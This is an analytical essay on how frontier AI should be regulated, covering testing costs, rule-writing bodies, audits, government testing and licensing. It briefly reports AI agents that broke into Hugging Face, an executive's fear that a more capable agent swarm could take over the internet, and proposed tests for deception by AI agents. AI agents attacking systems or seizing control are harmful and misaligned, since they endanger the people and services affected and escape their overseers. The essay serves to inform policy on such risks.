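As for balance, $1.9 million is small next to the hundreds of millions a leading system costs, and the delay probably matters more than the money. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. According to the post, if a model stays on its developer's servers, releasing it first and tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem may be tolerable, as long as misuse is unlikely in the meantime.

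That reasoning fails for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand a trial before a developer releases a highly capable open-weight model, while accepting question sets and periodic shared trials for a closed one. A trial would be excessive for a small model that does badly on the questions.

### When nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe

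One objection to balancing costs against benefits is that it requires a probability nobody knows. Let p be the chance that a model would enable a biological catastrophe, q the chance that a trial would lead the developer to prevent it, and D the damage. The expected benefit of the trial is p × q × D. If D is $1 trillion and q is 10%, a $2 million trial breaks even when p is 1 in 50,000. The benefit is $100 million if p is 1 in 1,000, but only $100,000 if p is 1 in a million. Experts can't reliably tell these probabilities apart, so a regulator could justify almost any test, or none, by choosing a convenient p.

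The objection does not affect the other two conditions. If two tests address the same catastrophe, p and D are the same for both, so a regulator can reject the more burdensome test without knowing either number, provided it can tell that the less burdensome one is equally informative. Uncertainty about p is also partly a reason to test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk became notably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The later estimates are not necessarily more accurate, however, and some forecasters may have followed the others.

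EU law does not require a precise calculation either. A measure fails only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, lets them act before the science is complete. Mougan and colleagues think testing carries considerable weight under this principle until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate. This approach works well for a $2 million trial of a frontier model, but it is weak protection against excessive demands, because officials can always say they are not yet confident enough.

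The same problem arises with residual risk, the danger that remains after a developer has taken precautions. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) compared two ways of deciding how much of this risk to accept. Their comparison covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The Commission's draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible", while the European Parliament's amendments brought in reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's approach because they considered it more workable and thought it made the value judgements involved more explicit.

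A duty to test "as far as possible" does not require knowing p, but it gives a developer no point at which it may stop, since it could always run another trial. A reasonableness standard does set a stopping point. Under negligence law, on which Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw, a court can call a precaution reasonable because the danger was foreseeable, the possible harm was grave and the precaution was cheap, without putting a figure on the danger. A biology trial for a leading open-weight model would meet that description fairly easily, but a tenth trial after nine reassuring ones probably would not.

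But reasonable people will disagree about the cases in between, especially when there are no past catastrophes to compare them with. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the decisions, and the people who would bear the risk to have a real say. The Code of Practice only partly provides this. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and must explain its decision to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

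## Who writes the detail, and how it is kept current

The EU AI Act gives frontier developers general duties, and a code of practice supplies much of the detail. California defined a reportable incident in the statute, so only the legislature can change the definition. Both laws are mandatory, but the European detail is easier to revise. The common claim that mandatory rules cannot keep up with AI is therefore mostly about who writes the detail and how quickly they can revise it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that most work on AI governance concerns which rules to adopt, and argues that law must also set up the institutions to produce and apply them.

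### Five places for the detail

Statutes can become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the same would have happened to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, four months after the veto, attention turned to the Chinese company DeepSeek and its leading reasoning model, R1. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's cost threshold would have taken a new bill and many months.

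The bill also had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which weakens the example. If $100 million bought that many operations, $6 million bought about 6 × 10^24, so DeepSeek's model would have been exempt even without the cost test. To cover the model, an agency would have had to lower both thresholds substantially, and the rules would then have applied to many smaller developers.

A legislature can leave the detail to others, and the choices differ in more than speed.

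| Where the detail sits | Speed of change | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Usually slow | Limited | Strong, through elections | High, but fairly visible |
| Agency regulation | Months to years | Depends on staff and budget | Indirect, through ministers, legislators and courts | Moderate, and higher if the agency relies on firms for information |
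| Code of practice | Months | Good, if outside experts draft it | Weak, unless officials must approve it | High, because firms can refuse to sign |
| Technical standard | Often years, because the drafters seek consensus | Good, but much of it comes from industry | Weak | High, and hard for outsiders to follow |
| Company plan | As fast as the company likes | Best on its own models | To the company's board and owners | None needed, since the company is the author |

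These are only typical speeds. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its safety framework in September 2025 and, seven months later, added new capability levels meant to catch less extreme risks earlier. The EU took about eight months to amend the AI Act in 2025 and 2026, as a deadline approached.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) advised the British government to keep most technical detail out of a planned AI bill. Departments, regulators and expert bodies would settle the thresholds, tests, reporting formats and testers' access to models. The government would bring the law into effect in steps. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute to advise on these details without becoming a regulator, because companies might cooperate less with a body that could punish them. The paper's contributors included staff from Anthropic,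 Microsoft and Meta, who had an interest in flexible rules, though it did not claim they endorsed every point.

The UK never passed the bill, as a July 2026 commentary in Observer points out. A statute that delegates the detail can adapt quickly only after the legislature enacts it.

Putting detail in rules that are easy to change also makes it easy to remove. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have to send one email every few months. The government abandoned even this light requirement after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute would have stayed in force until Congress repealed it.

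### Matching each requirement to an author

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding who should write the detail of each requirement. They first ask how specific the requirement can be, and then whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should make it that specific.

A requirement can be more specific if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. Specific wording also usually provides more legal certainty. Companies may interpret a vague duty in their own favour when their interests diverge from the public's, so in those cases the law should either be more specific or put them under closer oversight.

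Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, and how laborious each update is. Incentives also matter. A regulator that cares only about avoiding accidents may write rules that are too strict, while a standards body dominated by industry may write rules that are too weak. A higher body should be able to supervise the one that writes the detail. For example, a regulator can keep some control over a standards body by deciding for itself whether a company that follows the standard has obeyed the law.

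Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Three of them show how much the answers vary.

Rules on **evaluations** should stay general at every level, including in voluntary standards. The science is immature, and much depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The best technique can vary by model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best. A law could require "adequate methods" of testing. It could go a little further and name the abilities to test, and require that outsiders take part and that the results inform release decisions, but it should not prescribe a detailed testing regime.

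**Security of model weights** falls between the areas where companies should write the detail and those where regulators should. Effective controls depend on how each company has built its systems, and nobody is sure which attacks specific to AI will work. But national security agencies know a lot about determined thieves, including foreign states, some of it secret. Regulators and standards bodies could use that knowledge to write fairly specific requirements that a company might not come up with alone.

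Rules on what developers must tell the government can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what they need and many developers publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits. Companies also have a commercial reason to say little. Schuett and colleagues would let regulators write these requirements themselves, because regulators routinely collect information and industry has less influence over them than over standards bodies.

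The 2024 advice on evaluations has held up well. A statute that prescribed the virology questions on which o3 beat most experts would have needed changing by early 2025. The advice on information works for deadlines and routine facts, but less well for incidents, as California's fixed list showed after the attack on Hugging Face. An agency could instead publish examples under a general reporting duty and add to them after each unexpected incident.

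### Principles first, under close supervision

For the nine practices overall, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers followed them. Before release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would need the power to correct bad practices and would have to build expertise urgently. As good practice became clearer, regulators would replace more of the principles with rules.

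This advice rests on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still immature.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
6. Regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules.
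7. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also admit that the fourth doesn't clearly favour principles. A company that would twist a principle might also look for loopholes in a rule, so the assumption mainly supports closer oversight.

The fifth and sixth are in tension, because a regulator that knows too little to write a good test may also fail to notice that a developer has used a bad one. Schuett and colleagues think judging is much easier than prescribing, and that officials can ask independent experts for help. This is plausible when a safety case omits something obvious, such as an assessment of loss of control. It is less convincing when a developer says it has elicited a model's full ability, because hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether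 that is true.

Oversight is therefore the most important part of the advice for a legislature to keep, and it is also the expensive part. SB 53 has the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommend but lacks most of the oversight, because it gives California's officials no power to demand a better safety plan.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU recently had to revise its AI law, though not the part that covers frontier models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the separate duties for "high-risk" uses. For most stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. The law firm Steptoe says the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, which include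 frontier models.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until a few weeks earlier, companies had to prepare for that deadline without knowing whether it would still apply.

Observer presents the delay as an example of events outpacing a statute that tries to specify the future. The amendment itself instead attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to national governments that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Act states many of its high-risk requirements in general terms and relies on European standards bodies to explain how to meet them. Without the standards, companies had duties but no agreed way to show compliance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission had also missed two deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

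So the EU's main problem was unfinished detail. Apart from the start date, little of the problem came from putting too much detail in the statute. But late standards don't force a legislature to postpone a law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, also depends on unfinished standards. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), the Commission proposed in July 2026 to give the drafters two more months, and the law's own dates did not change.

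The AI Act's sixteen-month delay came with changes that missing standards can't explain. The EU weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, extended some of the relief for small firms to larger ones, and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Late standards and unprepared authorities probably caused the problem, but these changes suggest that complaints about regulatory burden also shaped the EU's response.

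According to the leasing industry group Leaseurope, the Commission first proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date. The final law sets the start at that date. This is clearer for companies, but the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are ready, unless the EU postpones the start again.

The code of practice for frontier models was also late. The Tony Blair Institute had expected it by April 2025, but it appeared that July, weeks before the duties took effect. It was still much easier to finish, because it covers about a dozen developers rather than every hiring tool and medical device in Europe.

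### Keeping a law current

Legislators can plan for change by letting an agency amend parts of a law. The EU allows the Commission to change "non-essential elements" of the AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus added a power to limit some high-risk duties where product-safety law already protects people equally well. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. They acknowledge that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do, and they would limit this power and keep the agency under political oversight.

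An agency can use this tool only on the parts of a law that the legislature hands over to it. The AI Act regulates models, for example, so the Commission can't decide to regulate companies instead. An agency may also leave its power unused. As of April 2026, the Commission had not used its power to change the Act's ageing compute threshold.

A scheduled review at least ensures that someone re-examines the rules. The AI Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the Act's duties, added to that list AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new ban combines a rule with a principle. It forbids systems designed to make such images and requires developers whose systems could foreseeably be misused this way to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

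A provision with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. This suits a list of required tests, because running tests that have become too easy for current models wastes effort. It is dangerous for a basic safety duty, because a deadlocked legislature could end the protection by doing nothing. A law could let the list expire every two years while the duty to test stays in force.

Winter and Bullock also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could require much stronger protection of model weights once any model passed a certain test of hacking ability. Legislators would decide on the response before an emergency, and developers would have no compliance costs if the emergency never came.

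These tools are part of a strategy that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it, by collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts, testing models and setting up audits. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because a 5% chance of handling such an important technology better would be worth far more. This argument applies to public money, and they want the burden on developers to stay negligible.

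People who favour strict rules now can object that if a government waits for clear evidence of a catastrophic risk, that evidence may be a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have usually predicted technology badly, and that rules for poorly understood risks often fail or backfire. They are right that government capacity takes years to build and would be useful under almost any law. But building it doesn't settle who will decide when to regulate, or on what evidence. If-then rules could settle this, provided that legislators can agree on the trigger before they know exactly what the risk is.

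### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a new American standards body write the detailed rules. Weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had suspended and then restored access to Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials had since improvised again in handling OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

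The new body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street firms and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government. It would write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception by AI agents. It would also choose the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and developers whose models fell below them would be exempt. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

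Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter and dropping those that no longer distinguish between models. No legislature could update tests that often. The body would eventually keep its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Industry funding could pay for specialists and computing power that a public agency might struggle to afford.

By the criteria of Schuett and colleagues, the plan does well on expertise and speed but badly on incentives. The developers would pay for the body that judges their products, and that body would initially consult them when writing its tests. TechCentral reports that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, which would help. A compulsory levy would also help, because no company could then threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

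Political pressure could also distort the decisions of the body, which would answer to the US government. TechCentral notes that the plan would leave in place the export-control powers that the government used against Anthropic in June. A developer could therefore pass every test and still face a sudden order under those powers.

The voluntary stage has also drawn criticism. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that comparable international bodies in finance worked because ignoring them carried penalties, and that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard", as TechCentral quotes him. Hassabis expects developers to take part because the frontier label would bring prestige. That may be enough while the tests are optional, but the label will be less attractive once seeking it means a delay and the possibility of failing.

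Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory. Developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in them, so the voluntary stage could last for years. Congress could set a deadline, as the Commission's first plan for the high-risk rules did, and the tests would then become compulsory even if some people still thought them imperfect.

Rules are harder to enforce on developers outside the United States. Hassabis wants the framework to cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, but TechCentral points out that the plan doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Z.ai submit their models. The threat of losing American customers might persuade a company that sells access to a closed model, but it would have much less effect on one that gives its weights away, because Americans could download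 the model from abroad.

Countries that use frontier AI but don't build it would also have no say. TechCentral, based in South Africa, objects that no African government would have a voice in a body that could determine which models reach its market. Hassabis hopes the American scheme will lead to shared international standards, but the United States and its AI companies would already have written the tests by the time other governments joined.

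## Who checks compliance with a general duty

A general duty is easy to write but, as Kaplow predicts, takes a lot of work to apply, because somebody has to decide whether each developer's precautions are good enough. For frontier AI, that takes specialists who can read a developer's test results, rerun some of the tests and notice what the developer left out.

### Three questions for an auditor

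An auditor can ask whether a developer published a safety plan, whether it followed the plan, and whether the plan was good enough. Suppose the developer promises in its plan to give every new model a virology test, and to add filters if the model outscores half the experts. The auditor can confirm that the plan exists by visiting the developer's website. To find out whether the developer followed it, the auditor needs internal records showing which version of the model staff tested, what it scored and when the filters went live.

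Judging the plan itself is much harder, because the auditor has to decide whether "half the experts" is a sensible threshold, whether the test would reveal a dangerous model, and whether the filters would stop a determined user. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact in the records and still answer these questions differently.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Will Illinois's audit answer it? |
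|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a plan? | The company's website and the list of subjects the law requires | Yes |
| Did it follow the plan? | Internal records and people who can interpret them | Yes, if the plan is specific enough to break |
| Was the plan good enough? | Technical expertise, access to the model and a view of how much risk is acceptable | Mostly not |

### What Illinois will audit

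Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Much of the rest of the law closely follows California's SB 53. It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers in Illinois, like those in California, might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

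From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety framework provisions. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

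The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require auditors to read the documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviation and assessing the developer's internal controls in detail.

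The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. The statute gives officials only a redacted version, even on request, although the National Law Review (2026) lists the state as a recipient of the full reports. Officials deciding whether to sue may therefore see little more than the public does. The attorney general could probably obtain the full report during a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one.

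The audit covers whether the developer published a framework and followed it. It can reveal little about whether the framework was good enough, because the Act, like SB 53, sets no level of safety that a framework must reach. For example, a developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. The auditor can check that the review happened, but has no duty to repeat it.

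The ban on materially false statements may help a little, because it is in the same part of the Act, so the audit covers it. If a developer publicly claimed that its filters stopped nearly all dangerous requests, but its own tests showed that they stopped half, the auditor should report a breach. But the ban covers only claims that a developer chooses to make. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor need not check it, except where a missed report also shows that the developer departed from its framework.

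An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself, but it would supply some of the evidence for one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow the framework or failing to hire an auditor, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who overlooks a breach.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Some reports refer to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) identifies as the accord's subtitle. Microsoft's chief executive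 attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

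On 3 December the six companies and the administration agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore be in place a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Even after that, under the accord, they assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company itself.

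The accord sets no penalties for a company that breaks its word and names no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can attach conditions to foreign takeovers, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers and use "will" only about meeting regularly to discuss standards. This reading is slightly harsh, since the companies also describe themselves as "committed to doing this" in the closing lines, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. But a firmer verb would not have made the promise enforceable.

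The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The FTC could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December. It would have more trouble with a promise of "robust" controls, because nobody has defined the word. A company could also announce that it was leaving the accord before it stopped complying, which would make it hard to call its conduct deceptive.

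The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord favourably. It argues that audits can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt, and that letting companies choose auditors who don't need a government licence avoids many of the usual problems of regulating in advance. If something went wrong, the audit reports would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. The possibility of FTC action also gives the promises some force without a new law.

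It has considerable reservations about the accord, though. A new laboratory that never signed could ignore it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. Companies don't know whether a clean audit would protect them from legal action, or whether the government might respond to a bad one with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The Cato Institute worries that this leaves officials free to punish companies with little justification. A statute could remove much of that uncertainty by stating the penalties and who may impose them.

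The signatories accepted that putting the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Several bills in Congress would require audits, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. None had become law by late November, according to Tam. If one passes and its audits are at least as strict as those in Illinois, developers could comply with the federal law instead of the state one.

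### Private verification and who pays for it

Some people want private auditors to do most of the checking permanently. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Dean Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* against both leaving the industry alone and licensing it. Ball thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to handle, and that such a body would attract political pressure from the industry and its opponents. Ball would have a network of private organisations inspect the largest developers to check whether their claims about safeguards are true. Ball's examples are METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Government specialists would still test models for national security risks.

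Testing by outside specialists would go further than checking paperwork. If a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with a pathogen, an outside team can try to get past them. The result is evidence of both whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan works. Specialist organisations can also concentrate on one danger each. But they need access, and at present they mostly depend on the developer to grant it. For example, METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed.

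An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it. Illinois's ban on payment by results only partly removes that incentive, because the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and a critical report would cut the auditor's chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The auditor would lose $800,000 in expected fees from the next audit alone, even though its contract did not tie payment to the result. There are only a handful of large developers, so an auditor that lost one client could not easily replace it.

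An auditor also has a reputation to protect, since a certificate from a firm that passes everyone is worth little. However, reputation restrains auditors only if their mistakes are discovered. A weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years while the auditor continues to collect fees.

Ball has since supported a stricter arrangement. Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, called for mandatory audits "by independent expert bodies overseen by the government", according to The Week's *AI*. That oversight could range from an annual meeting to control over who audits whom, and the best evidence that the difference matters comes from Indian factories.

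### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the others under the old one.

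The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not choose its auditor or withhold payment. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

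The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator could close factories for severe violations. Honest reports would probably have achieved less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

Illinois's audits will resemble Gujarat's old system in the most important respect, since the developer will choose and pay the auditor. This would be fairly simple to fix. The Act already charges large developers fees to cover its administration, so the legislature could have them pay for audits through the same fund and let the agency assign the auditors. A second team could then recheck a sample of the audits. Developers must keep the full audit reports for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would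 help with the rechecks, but the state would need a right to read them.

The trial is weaker evidence about whether auditors could judge the quality of a plan. A chimney emits a measurable amount of dust, so a second reading can expose a false one. An auditor's statement that a developer ran a promised test can also be checked, by looking at the logs or running the test again. But no instrument can measure whether a capability threshold is too high. If a second auditor disagreed with the first, the first might be biased, or the question might be hard.

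Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and many auditors, but there are perhaps five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and few organisations are qualified to audit them. Several of these organisations already work with the developers. An agency could still rotate auditors and forbid them to do other paid work for the companies they audit, though this would further reduce the number available.

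The Trump administration has considered checking the auditors itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, suggests that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. This could work like Gujarat's repeat measurements, but only if the government has people who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

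### What governments can check for themselves

In California and Illinois, reports on frontier AI go to an office that mainly handles emergencies. Its staff know how to respond to a disaster, but it has had little reason to employ people who can evaluate a language model. Illinois at least has a way to pay for them. If its agency hired 15 specialists at $300,000 each, the annual cost would be $4.5 million. If five large developers split that equally, each would pay $900,000, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The agency would probably find it harder to recruit the specialists than to pay them, because the developers want to hire the same people.

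The agency must also publish a yearly report from January 2029 and can recommend updates to any part of the Act. An Illinois official who noticed that a poor definition was hiding serious incidents would therefore have a formal way to tell the legislature. California's annual review covers only who and what the law applies to.

National governments have more expertise. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests and publishes many results. In the same month, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly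 in new AISI tests* that the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

AISI also acknowledged that in a related set of tests it had let models process only 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, and it thought they might do considerably better with more. A developer's claim that its model could not complete an attack would deserve the same scrutiny, and an institute that has run such tests itself knows what to ask. A government needs this kind of knowledge to judge whether a safety plan is good enough.

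But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI, though it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The company's reasons are unconfirmed. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models, and British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism among American developers.

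The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. One refusal does not mean that voluntary testing has collapsed, but this one involved a model with relaxed safeguards from a family known for its hacking ability, the sort of model a government would most want to test. The refusal also weakens the Tony Blair Institute's argument that companies will cooperate more with a testing body that has no power over them, because AISI had no such power and Anthropic still left it out.

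Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing, and OpenAI wants it to have a central role in any new British regime, according to Mondaq. A statute would help most if it gave AISI the right to test models before release. If it provided only a legal identity and a secure budget, developers would still decide whether AISI got access. Even with a right of access, Britain's main leverage over an American company would be to restrict sales in the UK, which might not much worry a developer offering the model only to a few chosen partners.

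## Licences, approval before release and orders to stop

Even if Anthropic had submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, the institute could not have stopped the release over a bad result. A licensing law would give an authority that power by making an activity illegal until the authority approves it. Licensing is the most demanding proposal in the debate over frontier AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it would bind, each asked for parts of it.

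### Why a general duty might not be enough

If a harm is irreversible, somebody has to judge the precautions before it happens. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that such harms were getting close. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could perhaps take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear and not a measured risk, but if it came true, a court ruling afterwards would do little to repair the damage.

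A developer that acts on such fears when its rivals do not will lose ground to them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a four-month lead would lose about a third of it by waiting six weeks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. If the law made every developer wait, none would lose ground to another, at least in the countries that enforced it.

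A fixed requirement is also harder to reinterpret than a general duty. OpenAI and the Midas Project can disagree about which of OpenAI's two safety documents SB 53 enforces, but if the law required a regulator's approval before release, they would have little room to dispute whether GPT-6 Astra had been approved.

But a law can be too specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that when Anthropic gave itself rigid lists of safety requirements for future models, items that mattered very little were likely to take 95% of the compliance effort, and some of the biggest dangers turned out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Licensing partly avoids this problem, because the law can specify when a developer needs approval without specifying the tests.

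### From application to withdrawal

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, which opposes superintelligent AI, comes close to a classic licensing regime. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a looser design, its Advanced AI Framework, which lets developers go ahead but gives an agency ways to stop them.

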